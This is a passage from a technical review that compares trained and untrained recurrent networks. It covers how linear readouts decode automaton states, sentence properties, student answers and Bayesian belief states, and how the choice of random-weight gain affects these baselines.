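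Kolen's other objection, which applies to any network, is that the kind of machine a network appears to be comes from how the observer divides its state space. Suppose an observer records at regular intervals whether a dot on a spinning wheel is on the left or the right. Over all speeds of rotation, the records form a context-free language, in which runs of "right" precede runs of "left" of nearly equal length. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead, the same motion produces a context-sensitive language, which requires a more powerful machine.

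A linear readout also divides the state space in a way that the researcher chose. It is less open to this objection than clustering, because the labels are fixed in advance and the readout can fail, as Muškardin and colleagues found for most context-free languages. But its success shows only that regions with the right labels exist, not that the network moves between them as the automaton would. Michalenko and colleagues address that question with transitional accuracy.

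### Separation rank, generalisation rank and gain

A network that reacts to every difference between strings can separate more labels, but it also reacts to differences that don't matter. *Edge of chaos and prediction of computational performance for neural circuit models* (Legenstein and Maass, 2007) proposed measuring both effects directly. *Evolutionary aspects of Reservoir Computing* (Seoane, 2018) describes the two measures as ranks of matrices of hidden states.

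To measure the separation rank, a researcher feeds the network distinct inputs, records the state at a fixed time after each input begins, and makes these states the columns of a matrix. The rank is the number of linearly independent columns. If it equals the number of inputs, a linear readout can produce any labelling of them, so a high rank is good. The generalisation rank comes from a larger set of inputs in which some of the variation is noise, such as distorted versions of the same input. A low generalisation rank is good because it means the network maps the distorted versions to similar states.

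In exact arithmetic, almost any difference between inputs raises the rank of a random nonlinear network, even if its effect is tiny. The separation and generalisation ranks are informative only if we treat very small directions as zero, and they then depend on the gain $g$. In a wide linear reservoir, the direction for a symbol from $s$ steps ago has length proportional to $g^s$. Suppose the strings have 50 symbols and we ignore every direction shorter than 1% of the one for the latest symbol. We measure the separation rank on many unrelated strings, and the generalisation rank on versions of one string with the same last ten symbols and random earlier ones.

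| Gain | Separation rank | Generalisation rank |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 13 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 44 | 35 |

Raising the gain from 0.5 to 0.7 increases the rank by six for unrelated strings and by three for the noisy versions. Raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 increases both ranks by 31, so all the additional separation comes from early symbols, which count as noise here. If the label were parity, those symbols would matter as much as the others. Seoane notes that what counts as meaning or noise depends on the task.

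The one-unit network has the same trade-off. With $a = 0.8$, the first of ten symbols moves the state by 0.13, about 500 times as much as with $a = 0.4$. But a single threshold can no longer recover the last symbol, because the strings 000, 001 and 110 have the states 0, 1 and 1.44, and only the middle one ends in 1. With $a = 1$, the state is the number of 1s in the string. Parity then needs ten thresholds instead of 682 for strings of length 10, but the order of the symbols is lost. Verzelli, Alippi and colleagues (2020), in *Input Representation in Recurrent Neural Networks Dynamics*, find a similar pattern in reservoirs connected in a ring, where a small spectral radius preserves recent inputs accurately and a large one retains older inputs but preserves recent ones less accurately.

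In chaotic networks, noisy versions of an input can end up as far apart as unrelated inputs. In simulations of spiking cortical circuits that Seoane recounts, stronger and longer-range connections raised the separation rank but made generalisation worse. The difference between the separation and generalisation ranks was largest near the boundary between ordered and chaotic dynamics, where the circuits also performed well. Legenstein and Maass report that this boundary predicts the best parameter values quite well but not how circuits perform at other values, which is why they wanted a more direct measure. These circuits differ greatly from a tanh network reading formal languages, so the optimum may lie elsewhere in such a network.

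An untrained network's score depends on the gain as well as the label. A researcher who tests only one gain may overstate what training added, because the untrained network may have scored poorly due to an unsuitable memory length rather than a lack of training.

### Choosing a label that tests learning

Two automata of the same size can provide very different tests. In the parity automaton, a 0 leaves the state unchanged. If a 0 instead returns the automaton to the even state, the label is whether the number of 1s since the last 0 is even. The last five symbols of a random string include a 0 in 31 of 32 cases, and when they do, they determine this label. For parity, the last five symbols of a longer random string give no information about the label.

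An untrained contractive network should therefore do very well on the modified label. If its states form one tight cluster for each of the 32 possible endings, and the cluster centres are in general position, 31 units are enough for a linear readout to score at least 97%. Testing on held-out strings won't lower this score much, because new strings have the same 32 endings. High accuracy in a trained network would then be weak evidence of learning, even though the labels are automaton states.

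Before training anything, researchers can measure how accurately the last $k$ symbols predict a label as $k$ increases. If a few symbols are enough, they can choose a label with longer dependencies, or compare the trained and untrained networks only on strings whose recent symbols don't determine the label. For the modified automaton, those are the strings that end in a long run of 1s.

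## How close do untrained recurrent networks come on language and student data?

For a small automaton, we can calculate how many recent symbols determine a label. We can't do this for the tense or sentiment of an English sentence, so researchers have to measure how well an untrained network does. Most direct comparisons date from 2018 to 2021, when LSTMs were still a standard choice for language.

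### Sentence encoders with random weights

*No Training Required* (Wieting and Kiela, 2019) compares trained and random ways of turning a sentence into a single vector. All the random encoders start from GloVe vectors, which represent each word by 300 numbers learned from a large collection of web text. The simplest encoder ignores word order. It multiplies each word's vector by a random matrix and pools the results by taking the average or maximum of each coordinate over the sentence. The other two, a random LSTM and an echo state network, read the sentence in both directions and pool their hidden states. Each encoder produces 4,096 numbers per sentence, and only a logistic regression on those numbers is trained for each task.

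One of the trained encoders, InferSent, is an LSTM with the same architecture as the random one. Its training task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Wieting and Kiela retrained it on the same GloVe vectors. The other, SkipThought, is a GRU that took about a month to train on predicting the sentences before and after a given one. The evaluation used ten standard tasks, including sentiment, question type, paraphrase and similarity. Averaging the published scores (accuracy on eight tasks, correlation with human ratings times 100 on two) gives:

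| Encoder | Dimensions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled word vectors | 300 | 79.9 |
| Random projection | 4,096 | 81.8 |
| Random LSTM | 4,096 | 81.8 |
| Echo state network | 4,096 | 82.7 |
| SkipThought | 4,800 | 82.4 |
| InferSent, retrained | 4,096 | 84.5 |

Wieting and Kiela report that the best of three random encoders on each task is on average 1.7 points behind InferSent and 0.4 ahead of SkipThought. Choosing the best one for each task slightly favours the random encoders. The random LSTM is the proper untrained control for InferSent, and it is 2.8 points behind. The SkipThought comparison is less informative because, as Wieting and Kiela acknowledge, SkipThought used older word vectors.

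The gap between the best random encoder and InferSent varied by task. The random encoder matched InferSent at telling subjective from objective sentences and came within half a point on opinion polarity and on one set of film reviews. The random encoder was 3.4 points behind on product reviews and 2.9 points behind on one of the similarity tasks.

Wieting and Kiela use the loose version of Cover's theorem to explain why random projection helps. That explanation can't be right for the averaging encoder, because its output is only a linear map of the 300 averaged numbers. It could be right for their versions that take the maximum or apply a ReLU.

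### The word vectors were already trained

Only the encoders in *No Training Required* are untrained. The GloVe vectors place words with similar uses close together, so the encoder's input already contains much of what a sentiment readout needs.

Wieting and Kiela measured how much pretrained word vectors contribute by replacing the GloVe vectors with random ones. Comparing the best encoder for each kind of vector, they got scores 5.4 points higher on average with pretrained vectors. For the random LSTM with its usual weight scheme, random vectors lower the average from 81.8 to 74.6. Learned word vectors therefore add about 7 points in this architecture, while training the LSTM adds fewer than 3. On the film reviews where InferSent's lead was small, an LSTM with random weights and random word vectors scores 70.3. Learned word vectors raise this to 81.5, and InferSent reaches 83.5.

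The choice of weight scheme mattered even more. The usual scheme keeps each weight of the random LSTM within about 0.02 of zero. When Wieting and Kiela drew the weights from a standard normal distribution instead, the average fell to 69.4 even with GloVe vectors, probably because such large weights push the gates to their extremes. With only that scheme as the baseline, training would have appeared to add 15 points instead of 2.8.

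### Word content and word order

Wieting and Kiela tested what the sentence vectors contain using ten labels from *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\* vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2018). The table gives the accuracy on six of them.

| Label | Random projection | Random LSTM | Echo state network | InferSent | SkipThought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of 1,000 words occurs | 97.1 | 94.1 | 92.4 | 93.5 | 79.9 |
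| Tense of the main verb | 86.3 | 86.6 | 86.6 | 86.8 | 90.2 |
| Singular or plural subject | 81.5 | 84.0 | 82.3 | 84.8 | 86.2 |
| Sequence of main phrases | 71.3 | 76.2 | 76.2 | 78.2 | 82.1 |
| Two neighbouring words swapped? | 49.8 | 55.2 | 62.9 | 57.3 | 69.4 |
| Two clauses swapped? | 54.1 | 63.1 | 60.3 | 65.8 | 68.9 |

Random encoders did best where the label depends mainly on which words occur. The random projection recovered individual words better than either trained encoder. Tense and number can also be predicted partly from which words occur. Conneau and colleagues found that in 95% of their test sentences the main verb's tense was also the most common tense in the sentence, so a readout can do well on tense without finding the main verb.

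The random projection ignores word order, so it was at chance on swapped words. The random recurrent networks did better, so recurrence alone provides some sensitivity to order. The echo state network beat InferSent at detecting swapped neighbours. SkipThought beat the best random encoder by 6.5 points on swapped neighbours and 5.8 on swapped clauses, despite using older word vectors. Training is more likely to account for these leads than for SkipThought's lead on tense, which different word vectors could more easily explain.

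Conneau and colleagues fitted logistic regressions to the last hidden states of LSTMs, which is closer to the usual test of linear separability than pooling the states. They used pretrained word vectors and 100,000 labelled sentences per task. An untrained LSTM came close to one trained to translate English into French on tense (83.7% against 86.0%) and swapped clauses (64.5% against 66.1%). It was far behind on whether the object is singular or plural (71.8% against 85.5%) and on sentence length in six bins (32.6% against 82.9%).

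Training can also make a label harder to decode. The LSTM that Conneau and colleagues trained on InferSent's task scored 77.3% on tense and 76.6% on the number of the subject, both more than 6 points below the untrained LSTM's scores.

### A suspiciously good random network

One of the labels Conneau and colleagues tested was whether someone had replaced a noun or verb in the sentence with another word. With maximum pooling, the untrained LSTM scored 73%, against 50% for guessing, and most of the trained versions scored about the same. The researchers concluded that the architecture must have built-in biases that suit sentences, but they found the network's errors hard to explain. It classified 83% of the sentences as altered, when about half were.

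On the same label, Wieting and Kiela got only 49.7% from a random LSTM and 53.0% from InferSent. They also describe a flaw in earlier evaluations that may explain the difference. Software processes sentences in batches and pads the shorter ones with zeros until all are the same length. If the maximum includes the padding, a zero replaces every coordinate that was negative throughout the sentence. The evaluation software sorted sentences by length before batching, and in several datasets most of the affected sentences had the same label. In one set of film reviews, 91% of the affected sentences were positive. On product reviews, a random LSTM scored 84.0% with this flaw and 78.7% without it.

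Nobody has confirmed that padding caused the 73%, and the two studies used different word vectors. Still, the episode suggests that untrained networks can also help researchers find errors. If random weights do well on a label that should require understanding meaning, the researcher has reason to check for a mistake in the data or the pooling.

### The gap depends on how much labelled data the readout gets

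Zhang and Bowman also drew the word vectors at random, so no part of their LSTM was trained. Besides parts of speech, they tested supertags, 1,327 labels that describe how a word can combine with its neighbours. The table compares the first layer of the untrained network, averaged over two random draws, with the better layer of a bidirectional language model trained on 63 million sentences. The "word alone" column gives the accuracy of always choosing a word's most frequent label.

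| Label | Readout data used | Word alone | Untrained | Trained | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 100% | 89.9 | 93.8 | 96.9 | 3.1 |
| Part of speech | 10% | 88.6 | 90.6 | 96.1 | 5.5 |
| Part of speech | 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 | 20.3 |
| Supertag | 100% | 71.6 | 85.4 | 93.1 | 7.7 |
| Supertag | 10% | 68.3 | 77.0 | 90.1 | 13.1 |
| Supertag | 1% | 62.3 | 61.5 | 83.9 | 22.4 |

With all the labelled data, a readout on the untrained network scored nearly 14 points higher on supertags than one given only the word, so the network's hidden states contained usable information about context. With 1% of the data, it scored lower than the word-only readout on both kinds of label. Zhang and Bowman suggest that with enough examples the readout can memorise combinations of neighbouring words and their labels. A readout on a trained network needs fewer examples, presumably because training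 gives words with similar roles similar hidden states.

Zhang and Bowman's readouts had 1,000 hidden units, but the amount of labelled data probably matters for linear readouts too. When the labelled set is large, a small gap between trained and untrained networks may only mean that the readout had enough examples to make up for what the untrained network never learned.

In most of the trained two-layer LSTMs, parts of speech were easier to read from the first layer than from the second. The untrained LSTM had the same pattern, with 94% accuracy from the first layer and 90% from the second, so the pattern is not evidence by itself that training made the layers specialize. For supertags, the second layer was better in some of the trained networks but never in the untrained one, so training did change where that information was easiest to read.

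### Parse trees

A readout that has to fit a whole structure leaves less room for memorisation. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for a matrix $B$ such that, for any two words $i$ and $j$ in a sentence,

$$\|B(h_i - h_j)\|^2$$

is close to the number of links between them in the sentence's parse tree. One matrix has to work for all sentences. They applied the method to ELMo, a bidirectional LSTM language model, and to a control with a random LSTM layer of the same width on top of ELMo's trained word vectors.

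| Vectors | Tree links recovered | Rank correlation with tree distance |
|---|---|---|
| None: link each word to the next | 48.9% | 0.58 |
| ELMo word vectors, no context | 26.8% | 0.44 |
| Random LSTM on those vectors | 59.8% | 0.73 |
| ELMo, first trained layer | 77.0% | 0.83 |

Here ELMo, the trained network, recovered 17 percentage points more of the links than the random LSTM. The random LSTM's trees were mostly simple variations on a chain of neighbouring words, so its score of 59.8% is little evidence that it encodes syntax. The size of the training effect depends on the measure. The random LSTM's improvement over the chain was 39% of ELMo's in links recovered, but 60% of ELMo's in rank correlation. These scores show a difference of degree, although Hewitt and Manning say that suitable matrices exist for ELMo and not for the baselines.

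### Predicting students' answers

Knowledge tracing means predicting from a student's earlier answers whether the next one will be correct. In *On the Interpretability of Deep Learning Based Models for Knowledge Tracing*, Ding and Larson (2021) studied an LSTM whose input at each step is the skill a question tests and whether the student got it right. They compared the fully trained network with one where they left the LSTM random and trained only the output layer.

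They scored predictions by the area under the curve, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. The table also includes performance factors analysis, a simple model based on counts of a student's previous right and wrong answers on each skill. For the last column, they reordered the data so that questions on one skill no longer came in a block, but kept the order within each skill.

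| Dataset | Counting model | Untrained LSTM | Trained LSTM | Trained LSTM, reordered data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASSISTments 2009–10 (a) | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| ASSISTments 2009–10 (b) | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| ASSISTments 2009–10 (c) | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| ASSISTments 2014–15 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| KDD | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| EdNet | not given | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.68 |

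The untrained network scored only 0.02 or 0.03 below the trained one on every dataset. Ding and Larson infer that the trained network hasn't properly learned its recurrence and that its advantage over older models comes from projecting the data into a high-dimensional space. They warn that this space "may not be meaningful".

The gap between trained and untrained networks is small, but high dimension alone can't explain that. The models were scored by cross-validation, on answers not used for fitting, which dimension alone can't predict better than chance. The random hidden states must therefore contain information about the student.

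That information could be whether the student's latest answers were right. The inputs include whether each answer was right, and a random network is biased towards recent inputs. A student who has just answered several questions correctly will probably answer the next one correctly too. The reordering result supports this explanation. On the 2009–10 datasets, reordering lowered the trained network's score by 0.04 to 0.10, more than leaving the LSTM untrained did, so the trained network also relied heavily on recent inputs. Reordering the data for the untrained network as well would test whether the two rely on them equally.

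The output layer has a separate constant for each skill, so it can also learn how hard each skill is. This improves the score without using the hidden state. A readout with only those constants would show how much of the 0.79 comes from skill difficulty.

There may also have been little left to learn. Students guess and make slips, so even a perfect model would score well below 1, and nobody knows the highest achievable score on these datasets. The untrained network's share of the trained network's improvement also depends on the baseline. The share is 85% to 94% when measured from 0.5. When measured from the counting model's score, it is about 80% on the first dataset, roughly two thirds on the second and on KDD, and zero on the other two datasets for which the counting model has a score. These shares are rough because the published scores have only two decimals.

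### Current recurrent language models

The best-known recurrent language models today are Mamba, RWKV and xLSTM. The results for LSTMs may not carry over to these models, and no published study seems to have compared trained and untrained hidden states for any of them.

In *Syntactic Learnability of Echo State Neural Language Models at Scale*, Ueda, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2025) come closest to testing this for language. They trained echo state networks on about 100 million words, then measured how often each model gave a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair than to the ungrammatical one. Guessing would score 50%.

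| Model | Hidden units | Grammatical sentence preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Echo state network | 1,024 | 56.2% |
| Echo state network | 65,536 | 60.5% |
| GPT-2 architecture, same data | 768 | 58.7% |
| Fully trained LSTM | 512 | 67.8% |

The largest echo state network beat the transformer, but every model went through the data only once, which may have been too little training for a transformer. A fully trained LSTM with less than 1% as many hidden units did much better than either. Ueda and colleagues take this as a sign that gates are useful. But the LSTM differed from the echo state networks in both its gates and its trained recurrent weights, and only an LSTM with random recurrent weights could separate the two effects.

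Wagh and Singh (2026), in *Lost in State Space*, show why Mamba needs its own control. They fitted a small nonlinear readout to the final recurrent state of a pretrained Mamba model with 130 million parameters. When tested on grammatical acceptability, the readout put all 1,043 sentences in the same class. The states of unrelated sentences pointed in almost exactly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.9999. They attribute the failure to the geometry of the pretrained weights.

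The states must have carried some information, though, because a readout on the same kind of vector reached 79% on sentiment. Part of the paper's explanation is that Mamba's state decays slowly from the start because of how its designers initialise it. If so, an untrained Mamba might have the same problem, and training would not be the cause.

Researchers still use random controls for transformers. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searches the individual dimensions of three language models for interpretable features and repeats the search on copies with random weights. The random copies scored between 0.60 and 0.68 and the trained models between 0.76 and 0.84, where chance is 0.5. The paper attributes the random copies' scores to similarities between input vectors that the random layers preserve.

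### The same score from different features

When an untrained network does well, we learn only that a readout can get the label from a random function of the input, not that the trained network computes the label in the same way. Zhang and Bowman tested this by fitting readouts to name a neighbouring word from the hidden state. The untrained LSTMs did better at this than every trained one, although the best trained networks were better at tagging. The trained networks' success at tagging therefore can't come just from preserving neighbouring words' identities more accurately. Training had apparently discarded some of that detail and kept more of what matters for grammar.

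Ding and Larson gave their network, trained on student data, a simulated student who answers 100 questions on one skill correctly. The network's activations started in different places for different skills but ended in nearly the same place. In an untrained network, each skill has its own random input weights, so repeating different skills would probably lead to different states. If that is right, training had taught the network to treat a run of correct answers as a sign of general ability, even though this barely improved its predictions. They didn't run the simulation on the untrained network, which would have shown whether the convergence was learned.

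## Can beliefs about a hidden cause be read from an untrained network?

Researchers can calculate the highest achievable score when they generate the data from a process with known hidden states, but nobody knows it for real language or student data. The network receives only the outputs of the process. An ideal observer who knows the rules of the process and sees the same outputs can't be sure which state the process is in, but can calculate the probability of each state. Researchers call these probabilities the belief state.

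Two studies have looked for belief states in both trained and untrained recurrent networks. *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning* (Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues, 2023) found a good deal of belief information in untrained networks. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (Riechers, Elliott and Shai, 2025) reported high error for random networks and concluded that training creates the arrangement of the beliefs.

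### How an ideal observer updates beliefs

Let $b_t(j)$ be the probability that the process is in state $j$ after $t$ observations, and let $T^{(x)}_{ij}$ be the probability that a process in state $i$ emits $x$ and moves to state $j$. After observing $x_t$, Bayes' rule gives

$$b_t(j) = \frac{\sum_i b_{t-1}(i)\,T^{(x_t)}_{ij}}{\sum_k\sum_i b_{t-1}(i)\,T^{(x_t)}_{ik}}.$$

The numerator adds up all the ways of reaching state $j$ while emitting $x_t$, and the denominator makes the probabilities sum to 1.

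One of the processes that Riechers and colleagues used, Mess3, has three hidden states and emits the symbols a, b and c. At each step it stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. The new state then emits its own symbol (a for state 1, b for state 2, c for state 3) with probability 0.85 and each of the other two with probability 0.075. The formula gives these beliefs:

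| String read | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| a | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| aa | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| ab | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.05 |
| aab | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.04 |

State 2 is the most likely after the string ab, but state 1 is the most likely after aab. Both strings end in b, so the last symbol doesn't fully determine the belief.

Automaton states are a special case of beliefs. If the starting state is known, and the current state and symbol determine the next state, the belief puts all its probability on one state. In general, a belief is a list of probabilities, so researchers fit a linear regression that predicts beliefs from the network's hidden states and report how much of the beliefs' variance it explains. If the regression were perfect, hyperplanes would also divide the hidden states by which state of the process is most likely.

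### Networks trained to predict reward

Hennig and colleagues modelled experiments in which mice smell an odour and then receive a drop of liquid as a reward. Each time step stands for 200 milliseconds. The reward comes 6 to 14 steps after the odour, and the next odour comes at least 10 steps after that. In Task 1 every odour leads to a reward, while in Task 2 the reward is missing in 10% of trials.

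The network's only inputs are the odour and the reward, and both are zero on most time steps. An ideal observer must therefore track the time since the last event. The researchers represented this time with 25 hidden states, 14 for the wait after an odour and 11 for the wait before the next odour, so each belief is a list of 25 probabilities.

They trained GRUs with 50 hidden units to estimate value, which is the expected sum of future rewards with later rewards counting less:

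$$V_t = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k}\right], \qquad \gamma = 0.93.$$

Training reduced the squared temporal-difference error $r_t + \gamma \hat V_{t+1} - \hat V_t$, which compares the network's value estimates at neighbouring steps. Training never used the beliefs. In these tasks value is a weighted sum of the beliefs, so a network that represented the beliefs could easily compute it. But value is a single number, and networks with only two hidden units learned to estimate it accurately.

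For each task, the researchers trained 12 networks, fitted a linear readout on one session of 1,000 trials and scored it on another. They first added noise to every unit, with a standard deviation of 5% of that unit's own, so that the readout could not rely on minute differences. The average share of belief variance explained was:

| Task | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Task 1, reward always given | 0.38 | 0.61 |
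| Task 2, reward sometimes missing | 0.41 | 0.67 |

The untrained networks reached about three fifths of the trained networks' score. Training also made it easier for a logistic regression to identify the true hidden state, and the trained networks approached the ceiling set by the ideal observer.

Hennig and colleagues repeated the comparison with 2 to 100 units. Beliefs became easier to read from larger networks, both trained and untrained. Some of this improvement comes simply from having more units, because a linear readout of two units can only produce points in a plane, while 25 probabilities that sum to 1 can vary in 24 directions. The researchers point out that the untrained networks could improve because the readout was still fitted to the data, as in an echo state network.

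### A better random network

Hennig and colleagues used PyTorch, which by default draws the initial weights of a 50-unit GRU uniformly between about −0.14 and 0.14. They also tried reservoirs, which were GRUs of the same size with fixed random weights. The reservoirs' recurrent weights were a gain multiplied by a random orthogonal matrix, which leaves the length of every vector unchanged.

Over a range of gains, these reservoirs estimated value on Task 2 nearly as well as the trained networks. With a suitable gain, linear readouts could also recover the beliefs and the hidden states from the reservoirs. The best reservoirs had a gain of 1.9.

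A rough calculation suggests why the gain matters so much. Leaving out the biases, a GRU updates its hidden state by

$$h_t = z \odot h_{t-1} + (1-z) \odot \tanh\big(U x_t + r \odot W h_{t-1}\big),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies vectors coordinate by coordinate, and $z$ and $r$ are the gates. When the inputs to a gate are small, its value is about one half. Between events, if the hidden state is close to zero, the update is therefore approximately

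$$h_t \approx \left(\tfrac12 I + \tfrac14 W\right) h_{t-1}.$$

If $W$ is an orthogonal matrix times a gain $g$, the slowest-fading part of the state shrinks to about $\tfrac12 + \tfrac{g}{4}$ of its size at each step. The default weights aren't orthogonal, but their variance corresponds to a gain of about 0.58.

| Recurrent weights | Factor per step | Left after 14 steps |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch default | 0.64 | 0.2% |
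| Orthogonal, gain 0.9 | 0.73 | 1% |
| Orthogonal, gain 1.9 | 0.975 | 70% |

A default network has lost almost all trace of the odour by the latest time a reward can arrive, and the added noise would hide most of what is left. At a gain of 1.9, most of the trace remains, and different parts of the state fade at different rates, so a readout can combine them to estimate the elapsed time. By the same calculation, a gain above 2 would make the resting state unstable.

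Besides having a different gain, the reservoirs had zero biases and a range of input weights about 2.4 times as wide as that of the untrained networks with default weights. Still, an untrained network with default weights was clearly a weaker baseline than a well-chosen reservoir. The difference between 0.41 and 0.67 is a fair measure of how much training changed these particular networks, but it overstates the advantage of training over well-chosen fixed random weights.

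Choosing a gain is a form of fitting, so researchers who pick the best one should use separate data to do it. But this adjusts only one number, whereas training adjusted all 8,100 weights and biases of the 50-unit GRU.

### How long the networks remember

Trained networks and reservoirs still differed in how long their hidden states took to return to rest after an input. Hennig and colleagues let each network settle into its resting state, the hidden state it stays in without input. They then gave it one odour or one reward and counted the steps until the squared distance between its hidden state and the resting state fell below 0.001. They call these counts the odour memory and the reward memory.

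In Task 2, the beliefs return to rest about 15 steps after an odour, because the longest possible wait for a reward is 14 steps, and about 10 steps after a reward. The reservoirs with a gain of 1.9 took about 200 steps after an odour and, on average, just as long after a reward. This is consistent with the rough calculation, in which a factor of 0.975 per step leaves about 0.6% after 200 steps. The effects of both kinds of event should last equally long in a random network, because the input weights for both come from the same distribution.

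Of the 24 trained networks, 22 had a single resting state, and all 22 had a longer odour memory than reward memory, whichever task they were trained on. Across network sizes, this difference was positive only in trained networks. Training also fitted the networks to their own task. Odour memory lasted longer in every Task 1 network than in any Task 2 network, presumably because Task 1 never required a network to stop predicting a reward.

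A readout can ignore parts of the hidden state that no longer matter, so a long memory doesn't make beliefs harder to read. A reservoir can carry the information an observer needs even if it doesn't discard that information at the right time. The readout scores did not show whether a network discards information at the right time, because they measure only whether the information is present.

Hennig and colleagues found that training also improved belief readouts in a task with small and large rewards. Reward size stayed the same for five trials at a time, so a network had to remember earlier rewards to predict the next one. After training, the hidden state settled in one of two places between trials, depending on the size of the recent rewards. If nothing happened for long enough, it returned from either place to the same resting state.

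### High error in random networks

Riechers and colleagues trained Elman networks, LSTMs, GRUs and transformers to predict the next symbol of a string. The recurrent networks had four layers of 64 hidden units, and all networks read strings of up to eight symbols. The researchers joined the activations of all layers and fitted a linear regression to predict the belief state from these 256 numbers.

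The four processes were Mess3, Bloch Walk, FRDN and Moon. No model with finitely many ordinary hidden states can describe the last three. A small quantum system can generate Bloch Walk and FRDN, but no finite quantum system can generate Moon. For each of these three, a short list of numbers still summarises everything the past implies about the future. The list is updated by the same kind of formula as for Mess3, except that the entries of the matrices need not be probabilities. The networks were ordinary software and read ordinary strings.

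After training, all the architectures fitted the beliefs closely. For transformers and LSTMs on Mess3, Bloch Walk and Moon, Riechers and colleagues also compared the angles between beliefs in the readout with the true angles, and these agreed with an $R^2$ of 0.99 to 1.00. Random networks fitted the beliefs poorly on all four processes. They take this to mean that the structure comes from training, not from the architecture or the high dimension.

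The paper shows the random networks' errors in a bar chart but doesn't give the values in the text. The only comparison it states in numbers is for Bloch Walk, where the error for both the transformer and the LSTM fell by more than 80% from that of the random network, mostly in the first 20 to 40 epochs.

The paper describes the control only as untrained networks with random weights. It doesn't specify the distribution of the weights, and the researchers didn't vary the gain. The recurrent networks ran in PyTorch, so if the researchers kept its default initialization, the gain was again about 0.58. They used the same random seed throughout, so their results don't show how much the baseline varies from one draw of the weights to another.

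The two studies differ in many ways at once:

| | Hennig and colleagues | Riechers and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training target | Value | Next symbol |
| Main content of the beliefs | Time since the last event | Which symbols came, and in what order |
| Recurrent network | One GRU layer of 50 units | Four layers of 64 units |
| Random weights | PyTorch default, and orthogonal at many gains | Not specified, gain not varied |
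| Score | Variance explained in a new session, after adding noise | Root mean squared error on the fitted strings |

The last difference probably has little effect on overfitting, because Mess3 has 9,840 strings of up to eight symbols and Bloch Walk has 87,380, both far more than the 256 activations. But the choice of score makes the results hard to compare.

### What an 80% drop in error means

Unexplained variance is proportional to the square of the root mean squared error, so an 80% drop in that error leaves one twenty-fifth of the unexplained variance. The trained network would then explain about 98% of the variance if the random one explained 41%, as in Task 2, and 99.6% if the random one explained 90%. We therefore can't tell from the relative drop whether the random network did badly in absolute terms.

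When the reward-task results are converted to root mean squared error, training lowered the error by only about 21% and 25%. The studies' results may thus differ less for untrained networks than for trained ones, likely because of the training target. A network can estimate value well without representing all 25 probabilities, but to predict the next symbol well, it must keep any information about the past that affects later symbols. Hennig and colleagues suggest testing a network trained to predict its next observation.

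### Some beliefs are harder for random networks

The processes also differ in how much of the belief can be recovered from a simple memory of the input. For Mess3, this can be calculated from the published probabilities. The last symbol explains 60% of the variance of the hidden state. The variance of the beliefs, averaged over strings of one to eight symbols, is at most 77% of the hidden state's, so the last symbol explains at least 78% of the variance of the beliefs.

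Even a random network should make the last symbol easy to read. On Mess3, a readout that used only this symbol would explain most of the variance in the true beliefs, but it would place every string at one of three points. The true beliefs form a fractal inside a triangle. A plot of the readout would not show this fractal, so a missing fractal is weak evidence that an untrained network lacks belief information.

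Bloch Walk is much harder. It has four symbols, 0 to 3, and its beliefs are points in a disk. When the point is at the centre, a 0 or a 1 moves it up or down by about 0.27. If the point is already off-centre horizontally, either symbol also flips it to the other side and brings it slightly closer to the middle. The symbols 2 and 3 do the same with horizontal and vertical swapped.

An early 0 therefore raises or lowers the final belief depending on whether an even or odd number of 2s and 3s follow it. This is a form of parity, which an untrained network with a fading memory handles badly. According to the published matrices, the last symbol explains only about 28% of the variance of Bloch Walk beliefs. A linear reservoir that remembered every symbol perfectly would do little better, because the contributions of earlier symbols nearly cancel on average. A network has to multiply inputs from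 different times to use those earlier symbols.

The beliefs in the reward tasks are closer to what a reservoir already provides, because they depend mostly on how long ago an event happened, and a reservoir's fading traces record elapsed time. The difference in processes may therefore explain part of the difference between the two baselines, and the untuned gain may explain another part. Both explanations are conjectures, because neither study changed one factor while keeping the rest fixed. Riechers and colleagues have published their code and checkpoints, so others could score random networks at several gains against the same beliefs.

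### Later studies

No study seems to have repeated the gain sweep on the processes that Riechers and colleagues used. *Online reinforcement learning of state representation in recurrent network* (Tsurumi, Kato and colleagues, 2025) followed up on the reward networks with a learning rule meant to be more plausible for a brain. In its task, a reward always came three steps after a cue. At every network size, from 5 to 40 units, networks with trained recurrent weights estimated value more accurately than networks in which only the readout was trained.

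Tsurumi and colleagues ran their networks continuously from trial to trial. They explain that an untrained network's response to the cue depended on what had happened before, so the same cue could produce a different hidden state each time.

Their baseline may also have performed worse because of its gain. They drew the weights from a standard normal distribution regardless of network size, which corresponds to a gain of about 2.2 for 5 units and 6.3 for 40. Larger untrained networks therefore had higher gains, and they performed somewhat worse beyond about 20 units. A smaller gain might have made the responses more consistent, but they did not test one. They also measured errors in value, not how well a readout could recover beliefs.

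In *Neural mechanisms of flexible perceptual inference*, Schwarcz, Bauer and colleagues (2025) studied a task in which an agent receives "go" and "nogo" signals and earns a reward only if it acts when a hidden state is safe. In the safe state every signal is "go", but some signals in the unsafe state are also "go", and their proportion changes without warning. A long run of "go" signals could therefore mean either that the state has become safe or that the signals have become less reliable.

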